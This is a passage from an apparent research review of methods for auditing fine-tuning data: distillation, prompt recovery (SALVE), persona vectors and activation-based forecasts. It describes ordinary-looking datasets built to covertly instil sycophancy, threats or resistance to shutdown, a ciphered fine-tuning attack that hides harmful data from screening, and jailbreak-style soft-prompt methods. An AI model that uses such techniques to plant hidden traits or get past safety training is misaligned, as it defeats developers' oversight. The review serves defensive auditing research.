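| Task | Texts or pairs kept | Random real examples | Maekawa and colleagues | Vo and colleagues | All real examples |
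|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 40 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 92.5 |
| IMDb | 25 | 60.4 | – | 71.6 | 91.2 |
| AG News | 120 | 78.1 | – | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| QQP | 40 | 59.1 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 89.5 |
| MNLI | 60 | 40.1 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 86.8 |

Both methods beat random selection, but they recover much less of the full dataset's effect when the task requires judging how two sentences relate. On MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%, BERT scores 36 points lower when trained on even the better distilled set than when trained on the full dataset. The AG News result is also less certain, because Vo and colleagues report 86.5% for the same method in another comparison.

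Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, optimise the text more directly. They adjust a set of embeddings until their gradient on the pretrained model resembles that of the real data. They then replace each embedding with the closest of the model's 200 most probable next tokens, which keeps the text fluent. They alternate between these two steps 30 times, with a penalty that pulls the embeddings towards real tokens. Finally, they discard texts that seem mislabelled or match the gradient badly.

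They tested this on Microsoft's Phi and describe it as the first distillation method with readable output to work with models of billions of parameters. Phi classified 69.6% of SST-2 reviews correctly before fine-tuning. Five synthetic reviews raised this to 87.0%, while five random real ones lowered it to 53.6%. The advantage nearly disappeared with 100 reviews, where synthetic ones gave 90.0% and random real ones 89.7%. Using 1,000 real reviews gave 91.2%. Fine-tuning on twenty synthetic reviews optimised for Phi also brought Llama-3.2-1B to 89.4% and OPT-1.3B to 87.0%, though random real reviews worked slightly better for OPT.

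The output is readable, if a little odd. One negative review begins "Terribly bad and boring to me as a person who values quality content". Readability also helped the training, since accuracy fell to 80.8% when the researchers used the nearest token without considering fluency.

Matching the gradient only at the starting weights works if fine-tuning doesn't move the model far. Suppose the real and synthetic gradients differ by ε at the start, and each changes by at most β per unit of distance the weights move. After the weights have moved a distance δ, each gradient has changed by at most βδ, so the two differ by at most ε + 2βδ. The guarantee is therefore weaker later in training, when some unintended traits appear.

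To save memory, Nguyen and colleagues match only the gradient of the model's last layer. This slightly improved accuracy on SST-2, but it may not be enough for every trait, since in Madl's experiments sycophancy passed to the student mainly through its inner layers.

All three methods also favour typical examples, which should worry an auditor. Maekawa and colleagues match gradients to examples from the centres of clusters, partly to avoid borderline cases with large gradients. Nguyen and colleagues remove texts that don't seem to fit their label. Vo and colleagues give less weight to examples that are hard to learn, because many of these are mislabelled or noisy. These choices make sense for training a good classifier, but if a few hundred strange examples teach a model an unsafe habit, these methods may leave out exactly those examples. Vo and colleagues recommend auditing a dataset for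 bias before distilling it, because distillation can concentrate the dataset's biases.

### Readable text can still have a hidden effect

Even a readable distilled set helps an audit only if people can work out what its examples do. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) investigated how precisely synthetic text can control a model. Their method, Dataset Policy Gradients, trains a generator to write examples that have a chosen effect on a second model, the target. The effect must be measurable as a number Φ that depends smoothly on the target's weights, such as its error on a particular text.

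In each round, the generator writes a batch of examples and the target trains on them. Each example i then receives the reward

rᵢ = ∂Φ/∂wᵢ, evaluated with every w equal to 1

where wᵢ is the example's weight in training. The reward measures how much Φ would increase if that example counted slightly more. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write examples with high rewards, and the target goes back to its original weights for the next round. This is much cheaper than giving a whole dataset one score, because each training run produces a separate reward for every example.

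The generator was a Llama 3.2 model told to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, with no mention of the goal in its prompt. In one experiment, the goal was to draw the number 67 in the weights of GPT-2, a smaller model from 2019. Each pixel was one weight in a 6 by 7 block of the output layer, and training had to increase the weights for one colour and decrease them for the other. The first attempt came close, and the second, with different articles, got all 42 pixels right after 96 steps of ordinary training on the generator's text. In another run, training on the paraphrases produced a QR code of 21 by 21 pixels that a scanner could read.

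The paraphrases written for the number 67 still looked like paraphrases. One of them, about the German rally co-driver Timo Gottschalk, is clumsy, but nothing in it suggests a number. Other goals affected the text in very different ways:

- When the goal was to make GPT-2's output weights smaller overall, the text turned into gibberish. A reader would notice that something was wrong but couldn't have guessed the purpose.
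- When the goal was to improve the target's predictions of Spanish stories, the generator started writing stories and later switched to Spanish.
- When the goal was to teach the target a particular 32-character identifier, the generator learned to print the identifier.

In the Spanish experiment, Thrush and colleagues also trained a generator with a simpler optimiser for the target, and it didn't learn to write in Spanish. Training Llama 3.2 on 10 million tokens of its text still lowered the model's perplexity on Spanish stories from 204 to 54 (lower perplexity means better prediction). Perplexity was 31 after training on text from the generator that did write Spanish, and 218 after training on text from the original generator.

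So optimised text sometimes shows its effect openly and sometimes doesn't. A pattern in the weights has no natural expression in words, whereas Spanish does. Flattery and hostility can also be expressed in words, which gives some hope that distilling a dataset that teaches flattery would produce flattering examples. Demonstrating a behaviour is an easy way to teach it, as *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* points out, but the paper also shows that there are other ways.

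Its researchers used four methods, one of them based on Dataset Policy Gradients, to search for ordinary-looking data that would give Qwen3-1.7B one of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or threatening the user. For the policy-gradient version they defined Φ as the average of

log Pr(y⁺ | x) − log Pr(y⁻ | x)

where x is a test prompt, y⁺ an answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ a neutral one. The four methods together produced 6,575 datasets that raised the rate of their target behaviour. Each had about 150 examples, which is small enough to read in full. In one of them, everyday questions with no connection to distress trained the model to respond to criticism with repeated apologies.

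Machine-learning researchers then looked at 64 of these datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each one caused. Most datasets caused more than one, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, partly because it often chose resistance to being shut down, which two-thirds of them caused.

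This was a hard test, because the search had favoured datasets with surprising effects and participants spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each. Many of the effects were weak, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Examples distilled from an ordinary dataset may be easier to interpret. Still, reducing a dataset to a readable size doesn't guarantee that experts can predict what it teaches.

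### What it would take to test distillation as an audit

No published study seems to use distilled examples to audit a language model's values or unsafe behaviour, although one could easily be missed in such a large literature. A good first test would use data with a known effect, such as the insecure-code dataset and its educational counterpart. Researchers would distil each dataset without giving the method any information about misalignment, then fine-tune the same starting model on each result.

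The test would have to measure behaviour in open-ended answers. A distilled set might teach the coding task well but lose the broader effect, and accuracy on the task wouldn't reveal this.

The distilled set S should also change the model's behaviour about as much as the full dataset D does:

B(M trained on S) ≈ B(M trained on D)

This should hold across several seeds and many behaviours, including some that D leaves unchanged. Otherwise S might reproduce the misalignment but also make the model rude, and the auditor would wrongly blame D for the rudeness. The natural baseline is an equal number of random real examples, which were surprisingly close to the synthetic ones in performance in the experiments with Phi.

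S can be fluent without helping an auditor predict what D will teach. To test whether it helps, people or LLM judges who don't know the outcome of fine-tuning should try to predict it, some from S and others from a random sample of D. Distillation is useful only if those who read S predict the outcome better. With the insecure-code datasets, for example, they should be able to tell which dataset's requests give an innocent reason for wanting insecure code.

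Number sequences generated by a teacher model that prefers owls would be an especially interesting case. A method that could write any text might produce more numbers, which would preserve the preference but wouldn't help the auditor. If it had to write ordinary prose, it might produce sentences about owls, because these could push the model in a similar direction, or it might find no prose that matches well. The generator that drifted into Spanish makes the first outcome conceivable, but nobody seems to have tried this.

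Checking that S and D have the same effect requires training on D, so distillation can't fully replace that expensive training run. Since the run also lets an auditor measure known traits directly, distillation would be most useful for suggesting traits that nobody had thought to measure.

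## Can a dataset be turned into a readable prompt?

A system prompt can make a model love owls without changing its weights. An auditor could therefore look for a prompt that has roughly the same effect as training on a dataset, and read that instead of the data. "You love cats" is much easier to interpret than 10,000 lists of numbers.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) develop this idea in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Instead of adjusting the weights, as SFT does, they keep the starting model fixed and look for the system prompt s that minimises

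L(s) = average over examples (x, y) of −log Pr(y | s, x)

where x is a user's prompt and y the response to it. This is the ordinary SFT loss, so the best s is the prompt under which the starting model would most probably have written the dataset.

### Why a dataset can identify its prompt

Suppose a teacher with the system prompt s* wrote the responses, and the auditor has the same model without the prompt. With unlimited data, the loss is

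L(s) = H + average over x of KL( Pr(· | s*, x) ‖ Pr(· | s, x) )

H is the entropy of the teacher's answers, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows s*. It doesn't depend on s. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log Pr(y | s*, x) − log Pr(y | s, x) over the teacher's answers. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so no prompt can have a lower loss than s*.

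To show that no other prompt ties with s*, Hu and colleagues build on a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The theorem says that if a transformer, the standard type of language model, starts with random weights and is trained for a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one it has a different internal state for every different input. The difference between the states for two inputs is a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that random weights have zero probability of being in it. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the difference isn't zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six real models and found no two inputs that gave the same state. Hu and colleagues extend the argument from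 internal states to output probabilities.

In principle, the number sequences of a cat-loving teacher identify the exact wording of its prompt. But the theorem shows only that the true prompt fits best, not by how much. "You love cats" and "You adore cats" probably lead to almost the same sequences, so in a finite sample the wrong one could fit better. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's answers are unfiltered and sampled at temperature 1, which means that each token is drawn with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Hu and colleagues' own experiments meet neither condition, because they use Qwen's default settings, which rule out unlikely tokens and penalise repetition, and they discard badly formatted answers.

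Most fine-tuning datasets also have no true prompt, because people or several different models wrote them. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses coin flips to show that the best prompt for such data can be misleading. Suppose a model was trained on flips from two equally common kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%, and we want a ten-flip prompt that makes it predict flips of the 70% coin. Ten heads is a better prompt than seven heads and three tails, because it makes the 70% coin about 276,000 times as likely as the other one, compared with about 340 times. But someone who didn't know which coins the model was trained on would conclude from this prompt that the coin always lands heads. In the same way, a prompt recovered from slightly flattering data might describe an extreme flatterer.

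### How SALVE searches for a prompt

Searches that build a prompt by swapping one token for another tend to produce gibberish. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of objective to recover prompts from a model's answers. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of word fragments with a KL divergence of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4's sensible guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. Adding a penalty for unnatural text didn't improve the fit.

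A soft prompt avoids this search. It is a sequence of embeddings that replaces a text prompt but needn't correspond to any words, so gradient descent can optimize it. Converting it to text afterwards is as hard as converting distilled embeddings. The nearest tokens form gibberish that, according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), keeps none of the soft prompt's benefit. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) reports that the nearest tokens can contradict what the soft prompt does.

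The method that Hu and colleagues propose, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), gets the model to translate the soft prompt itself:

1. Train a soft prompt of 128 embeddings to minimise the loss on the dataset, with the model's weights fixed.
2. Leave the soft prompt in place and ask the model to repeat its system prompt. Sample 64 possible first sentences.
3. Put each sentence, as ordinary text, where the system prompt goes, and measure the loss on 256 training examples. Keep the four sentences with the lowest loss.
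4. Sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four, score the longer prompts in the same way, and again keep the best four. Continue for up to 12 rounds and return the prompt with the lowest loss from any round.

Step 2 relies on an ability that researchers don't understand well. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) provided some earlier evidence for it. The paper describes training the embedding of a made-up word so that the model gave wrong answers when asked for that kind of answer. When asked what the word meant, the model described incorrect answers. The search in steps 3 and 4 helps because the model often gives a stock reply such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeats the request.

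LARGO, an earlier method for getting around models' safety training, also asks a model to put a soft prompt into words. It then uses the text as the starting point for training another soft prompt and repeats the cycle.

### Recovering a favourite animal from numbers

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They used 10,000 sequences per animal and ran each method five times on each animal's set. The table gives the average loss on examples not used in the search, how often the untrained model named the animal when given the recovered prompt, and how many of each method's 20 prompts mentioned the animal.

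| Prompt or method | Loss | Answers naming the animal | Prompts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 80% | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| AutoDAN | 0.511 | 6% | 0 of 20 |
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |

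One of SALVE's prompts for the cat data begins by describing "a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". Each run took about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics processor.

In OPRO, a second language model, GPT-5.4-mini, proposes prompts based on some of the data, then uses their scores to propose new ones. Its best prompt for the cat data described a strict solver of number puzzles, which fits the visible text reasonably well. The other four unsuccessful methods use gradients to choose tokens and produced mostly nonsense.

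These baselines can work when the instruction is visible in the data. When Hu and colleagues told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO recovered the rule in all five runs and GCG recovered it in four.

A low loss is weak evidence that a prompt has captured the trait. GBDA's nonsense prompt closed 63% of the loss gap between the empty prompt and the true one, not far behind SALVE's 76%, yet it barely affected the model's favourite animal. LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data was readable but praised the beauty of cats. An auditor can catch the first failure by giving the prompt to the untrained model and measuring its behaviour. This test wouldn't catch the second, because the cat prompt would presumably make the model talk about cats.

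### Recovering traits from preference pairs

SALVE can also minimise the DPO loss, so Hu and colleagues tried it on pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, which keeps the pairs that best agree with a trait prompt. They used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, to score 740,000 pairs from the Tulu 2.5 preference dataset. They kept 25,000 pairs that agreed with a prompt for extreme sycophancy, 25,000 that agreed with a prompt for an evil AI, and a random 25,000 as the control.

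The researchers ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models. An LLM auditor then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would teach, and an LLM judge checked whether any guess matched the trait. They repeated this ten times per prompt. The average success rate was 62% for sycophancy and 74% for misalignment. For prompts from the random pairs, the rates were about 3% and zero, respectively.

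One of the control prompts was empty, yet the auditor guessed sycophancy in four of its ten attempts. Sycophancy is a common side effect of fine-tuning and so a natural guess without evidence, which is why a moderate score for a single prompt means little.

The results also varied a lot between runs. With OLMo-2-1B and the sycophancy data, one run produced an instruction to agree with everything the user says, which scored 100%, and another produced an instruction to make mean remarks, which scored zero. One of the Qwen2.5-7B prompts for the same data described a sarcastic assistant that sends cat pictures. An auditor who ran SALVE only once could easily have concluded the opposite of the truth.

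The method also worked with some models other than OLMo-2-1B, which had selected the pairs. For sycophancy, the average success rate was 100% with OLMo-3-7B and 87% with Rnj-1, compared with 63% for OLMo-2-1B. It was only 30% with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The theory gives less support here than for number sequences. Hu and colleagues prove that the selection prompt minimises a modified version of the DPO loss, but only for the model that did the selecting, and they don't show that it is the only minimiser.

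### Traits that are in the data but that the student doesn't learn

SALVE can recover a trait from a dataset even when training on that dataset wouldn't give a student the trait. Hu and colleagues generated number sequences with four models and used LoRA to train a student from the same model on each dataset. The Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B students hardly changed their favourite animal, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate, but SALVE reliably recovered the animal from those datasets too.

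Their explanation is that the data contain the teacher's instruction but standard training absorbs it poorly. They tested this by making training more like learning a system prompt. In one experiment, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the end of the student's system prompt during training and testing, to give the model more places to store an instruction. In another, they trained only the input embeddings, which lets the student change the meaning of the tokens in its system prompt. Both changes strengthened the animal preference and made it appear in the Llama models. Training only the output embeddings, which have the same number of weights, had less effect.

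There is separate evidence that students store the preference in their system prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, switched a Qwen student's LoRA matrices on and off at different tokens. The student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles when the matrices were on only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, and lost it when they were on everywhere except that word.

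The preference can disappear when the system prompt changes. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers to questions about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. With Qwen's default prompt, 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training. Developers who train with one system prompt and test with another could wrongly conclude that the data had no effect.

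Morgulis and Hewitt found a similar gap in *Subliminal Steering*, where they biased the teacher by adding a vector to its activations. They froze the starting model and trained a single vector to fit the teacher's numbers. The trained vector closely matched the original, even when the bias was a whole phrase, such as "AI is superior to humans", that the students remained unlikely to write. When the trained vector was added to the model's activations, the model produced such phrases in reply to neutral questions like "Who are you?"

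In preliminary experiments, though, this method failed on data from prompted teachers. SALVE instead did poorly with steered teachers, where only 22 of its 108 final prompts named the animal. In another 36 runs, the search found a prompt that named it but chose a different one with a lower loss. Each method works best when it looks for the kind of bias the teacher had, and an auditor usually won't know what kind that was.

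Recovering a trait with SALVE is therefore a reason to test for it, but doesn't mean the model will learn it. Recovery probably predicts learning better when the model and training recipe stay the same. When Hu and colleagues diluted the Qwen datasets with unbiased numbers, SALVE started to name the animal at about the same concentration at which students started to prefer it. Across different models, recovery was a poor predictor of whether the student would change. Even if the trait doesn't appear after training, the dataset may be unsafe to reuse, because another model or recipe could bring it out.

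### Mixed datasets and false alarms

A real fine-tuning dataset may teach coding, politeness, a writing style and a few unwanted habits, and a prompt of five to ten sentences will probably describe only the most prominent ones. As a rough illustration, in the pure animal datasets of number sequences, the true prompt lowered the loss by 0.113 compared with an empty prompt. If only 2% of a dataset carried the trait, the same prompt would lower the average loss by about 0.002, even if it did no harm on the other 98%. That is half the difference in loss between SALVE and a simpler version that samples complete prompts and keeps the best. Only about five of the 256 examples used for scoring would carry the trait. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting a dataset into parts and finding a prompt for each, but they haven't tested this.

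Like a distilled set, a prompt that fits the insecure-code dataset might capture the coding task but miss the broader misalignment. Hu and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

Hu and colleagues do report one test on data that is harmful in a more ordinary way. In a ciphered fine-tuning attack, the attacker first teaches a model a cipher with harmless examples, then trains it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher, so the second dataset looks like noise to anyone screening it. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on 317 of these harmful ciphered examples, using versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-31B that had learned the cipher. For each model and each of four ciphers, at least one of four runs produced a prompt that gave harmful instructions or referred to harmful topics. However, many of Gemma's prompts told the model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the data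 taught. The researchers suspect that Gemma's safety training influenced how it put the soft prompt into words.

A prompt can also leave out a behaviour that the starting model already shows. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. A language model rewrites a system prompt to earn more reward, and the researchers read the result to see which tricks the reward encourages. When the reward favoured agreeing with gullible users, one resulting prompt described how to recognise them and included instructions to confirm their suspicions. But in an early version of a word-puzzle task, the reward favoured leaving out criticism of the model's own work, and the prompt didn't need to mention this because the model already tended to do it.

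Nobody has properly measured how often SALVE raises false alarms on ordinary data. The random Tulu pairs are a useful control, but they produced only 15 prompts, and the researchers checked the auditor's guesses against just two traits. The auditor made five guesses about each prompt, and its guesses about other traits may have been wrong. For example, two of OLMo-3-7B's three control prompts identified the model as DeepSeek R1, which is from a different company. An auditor could reasonably report that the data would teach OLMo a false identity. Hu and colleagues don't say whether it did. To find out how far such warnings can be trusted, researchers would have to record the auditor's guesses for many ordinary datasets, train a model on each dataset, and count how many guesses come true.

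## Can the untrained model's activations predict what training will do?

An auditor who has the starting model's weights can run the dataset through the model and examine its activations, without first describing the data in words. These activations can carry information that a human reader would miss. If a dataset keeps producing activations like those of a flattering assistant, training on it may well make the model flatter people. "Untrained" here means not yet trained on this dataset. The model has already been pretrained, and often fine-tuned on other data.

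Forecasts of this kind require running the data through the model, which takes much less compute than training on it. They can be informative, as Sun, Conmy and Engels found when they forecast how Olmo's values would shift. The methods differ mainly in how much the auditor has to know beforehand.

### Measuring a dataset along a trait direction

The simplest method needs a trait that the auditor has already named. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "persona vector" for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extracted directions of this kind from Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning it on Dolci's SFT data:

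1. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes two responses to each of many prompts. One shows the trait and the other is neutral.
2. Llama reads all the responses, and the researchers record its activations at one layer for every token of each response.
3. They average the activations for the trait-showing responses, subtract the average for the neutral ones, and scale the result to length 1.

If v is the resulting vector, the dot product h · v measures how far an activation h points in the trait's direction. Bhalla and colleagues tested directions for six traits, including formality, overconfidence and sycophancy, on responses to 200 new prompts. They counted a response as showing the trait if its highest dot product exceeded a threshold. The F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every trait. These were easy cases, though, because GPT-4.1-mini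 had written the test responses on request and made the traits obvious.

To forecast the effect of an SFT dataset, an auditor can compare its responses with the ones that the starting model would have given anyway:

projection difference = average over examples (x, y) of [h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ)] · v

Here y is the dataset's response to the prompt x, ŷ is the starting model's own response, and h is the average activation over a response's tokens. The subtraction matters because training mostly teaches the model what it doesn't already do. Suppose the responses in a dataset of emotional support conversations average 2.0 along the sycophancy direction. If the model's own responses to the same prompts average 1.9, training will probably change its sycophancy little. For preference pairs, the rejected response can replace ŷ, since DPO trains on the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

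Like the score w used in logit-linear selection, the projection difference measures how far an example moves the model towards a trait the auditor has specified. It is calculated from activations, while w is calculated from the probabilities of responses.

The method assumes that the direction exists before fine-tuning, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption. The researchers extracted persona vectors from checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during pretraining. Adding vectors from early checkpoints to the finished assistant's activations still changed the expected trait. The researchers conclude that later training mostly strengthens or weakens directions that pretraining has already formed.

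### What a trait direction leaves out

A vector that detects a trait in text doesn't necessarily control that trait in the model's answers. Bhalla and colleagues also added each vector to the model's activations and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 2 for the trait, for following the request and for fluency. The best combined score was 1.58 for overconfidence but only 0.20 for avoiding conflict, even though the conflict-avoidance vector detected its trait just as well. A high projection may therefore mean only that the data contain the trait, which an LLM judge could also have detected.

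There is some evidence that these directions affect what a model learns. Nadaf describes another 2026 experiment, in which researchers trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the misaligned persona. The push raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it. A plausible explanation is that the weights had to move further towards the persona to fit the data and stayed there when the push ended. The experiment used one seed per condition.

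The projection difference also depends only on the data and the starting model, so it can't reflect the training recipe. Nadaf reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA moved its activations along the persona direction. Training all the weights on the same data, from the same starting point, did not, even though the projection difference would have been the same in both cases.

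### Simulating training with the data's average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a method that needs no trait direction and no specially written examples. They run each training example through the starting model and record the activation at its final token, at every layer. They average these over the dataset to get a vector m for each layer. Then they ask the starting model test questions while changing its activations a at each layer to

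a + α m

where α sets the strength. If the answers show a behaviour more often than before, they predict that training on the dataset would strengthen it. The auditor still has to think of the test questions.

For their main test, Wang and colleagues built datasets meant to give a model a preference for pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York City. People and language models had removed every example that seemed related to the target. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset with LoRA, then asked it for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target.

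| Target | Starting model | After ordinary data | After biased data | Predicted for biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close to the actual results. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted a rise, but it predicted about 13 points and the actual rise was 89. It predicted almost the same rise for pandas, so an auditor couldn't have used the forecasts to tell a mild preference from an overwhelming one. The method also underestimated the rate for pandas on the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, predicting 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%.

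The method predicted that fine-tuning on the biased data would strengthen the model's preference for New York, but it nearly eliminated that preference. The biased examples were probably not the cause, because fine-tuning on the ordinary data also nearly eliminated it. The model trained on biased data named New York slightly more often than the one trained on ordinary data, so the method may have detected this small effect but missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning on either dataset. The forecast would still have badly misled a developer who wanted to know how the finished model would answer.

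Wang and colleagues' method of choosing α makes even the successes harder to interpret. They tried values from 0 to 8 and used what they call the best result as the prediction. In their safety tests, where they report results for each α, the result they used was the highest rate, even when another α gave a rate closer to the actual one. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the highest rate cannot be lower than the starting rate. If they chose α in the same way for New York, the method could not have predicted a fall.

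It is also hard to tell how often the method raises false alarms, because Wang and colleagues counted changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied between models and tasks. This is why three of the rates after ordinary data are identical to the starting rates. The baselines, a keyword search and GPT-4o, found no sign of the biases, but this isn't very informative because the researchers had already used such checks to remove suspicious examples.

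### Insecure code and mixed data

The safety tests measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to get around its safety training. The starting rate was 40.75%. This time Wang and colleagues trained all the weights.

| Training data | Actual rate after training | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 44.85 | 52.10 |
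| Secure code | 47.85 | 45.05 |
| Insecure code | 45.40 | 44.85 |

The method correctly predicted that instructions without safety topics would do more damage than instructions with them, though it overestimated both effects. Its predictions for secure and insecure code were only 0.2 points apart, but training didn't produce the expected difference either. The model became slightly less safe after training on secure code than on insecure code. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method would detect emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues would have needed a model in which insecure code causes emergent misalignment and secure code doesn't, and test questions like those Betley and colleagues used.

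The predicted rise in the unsafe rate for the instructions about safety may not come from the content of the data. Subtracting the average activation vector raised the rate to between 46% and 48%, about as much as adding it did. If the vector represented what training would teach, we would expect subtracting it to lower the rate. The Reagan data did follow the expected pattern, as adding the vector increased mentions of Reagan and subtracting it reduced them.

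All the biased examples in a dataset pointed towards the same target, which made the task easier. Four examples of the Reagan data gave nearly the same forecast as 256. Wang and colleagues leave mixed datasets to future work, and averaging seems poorly suited to them. If 2% of the examples carry a bias, the average activation is

m = 0.98 m_ordinary + 0.02 m_biased

Making α 50 times larger would restore the biased part to full strength, but it would also amplify the ordinary part. In the experiments, the model's answers often turned into nonsense at an α of only 3.

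On one A100 graphics processor, the method took about seven and a half minutes to produce a forecast for Qwen3-14B, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for LoRA training. For datasets this small, though, an auditor could simply train the model and measure the result.

### Finding behaviours that nobody has named

Neither method helps with a trait that the auditor hasn't thought of, and some unintended effects would be hard to guess. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* mentions that a dataset of business skills used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to increase dishonesty, which an auditor might not have thought to test for.

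Bhalla and colleagues therefore start with a large set of concepts that the model already represents, and look for those that the data reward. They find the concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild an activation h as a sum of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The vector b is constant. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Many features are active on recognisable kinds of text, such as refusals or religious scripture.

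The SAE had about 65,000 features, with about 128 active on a typical token. It accounted for 83% of the variation in the model's activations on Dolci's preference pairs. The method can't detect anything encoded only in the remaining 17%.

Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters. They then looked for differences between chosen and rejected responses in two ways, which we call the response view and the prompt view.

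**The response view** first scores every preference pair on every feature cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score u is the average over the features in the cluster. Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features, and two pass the threshold in the chosen response and eight in the rejected one. Then u is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6, so the pair rewards the model for not refusing.

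Next, the researchers sort the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response. They ignore which response won. If they had used that information to form the groups, they would have been bound to find groups with large differences. For each group B and feature cluster T, they compute

Δ = average u for T inside B − average u for T in all other pairs

The subtraction removes differences that are common to the whole dataset. For example, if chosen responses are usually longer, many features will be active in them more often, whatever the subject. A strongly negative Δ for refusals in a group of requests for crime fiction would suggest that the data teach the model to refuse those requests less often than others.

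The 512 groups and 814 clusters form more than 400,000 combinations, so some large differences will arise by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and keep a combination only if Δ has the same sign in both halves. A combination with no real effect would still pass this test about half the time, so they also rank the combinations by the smaller of the two effects.

**The prompt view** starts from clusters of features that are active together in the users' prompts. For each cluster, the researchers select the prompts that express it most strongly and compare how the chosen and rejected responses differ on those prompts with how they differ in the rest of the data. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests, which is usually desirable, or refusing ordinary requests for advice. The researchers also built a variant for SFT data, which has no rejected responses.

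### How accurate were the forecasts?

Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci's preference pairs with DPO. They sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO, and used the SAE to measure which features had become more or less common. The response view's forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes, which is the R² of 0.9 that Goodfire reports. The prompt view's R² was 0.58.

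These are impressive results for a real dataset with many different effects. However, the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the results measure how well the method predicts behaviour on familiar kinds of requests. This is easier than predicting behaviour on something unrelated, because DPO directly trains the model to prefer the chosen responses to familiar requests. The test could miss a broader effect such as emergent misalignment.

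The researchers also used the SAE both to make the forecasts and to measure the outcomes, so an R² of 0.9 means that the method can predict changes in feature activity. Someone still has to work out what those changes mean. GPT-5-mini described each cluster after reading some examples, and the researchers checked clusters by hand. Naming clusters with a language model involves some guessing, although Goodfire argues that its method directly measures what a model will learn, whereas an LLM reading a dataset has to guess. Goodfire did the research and is building the method into its commercial platform.

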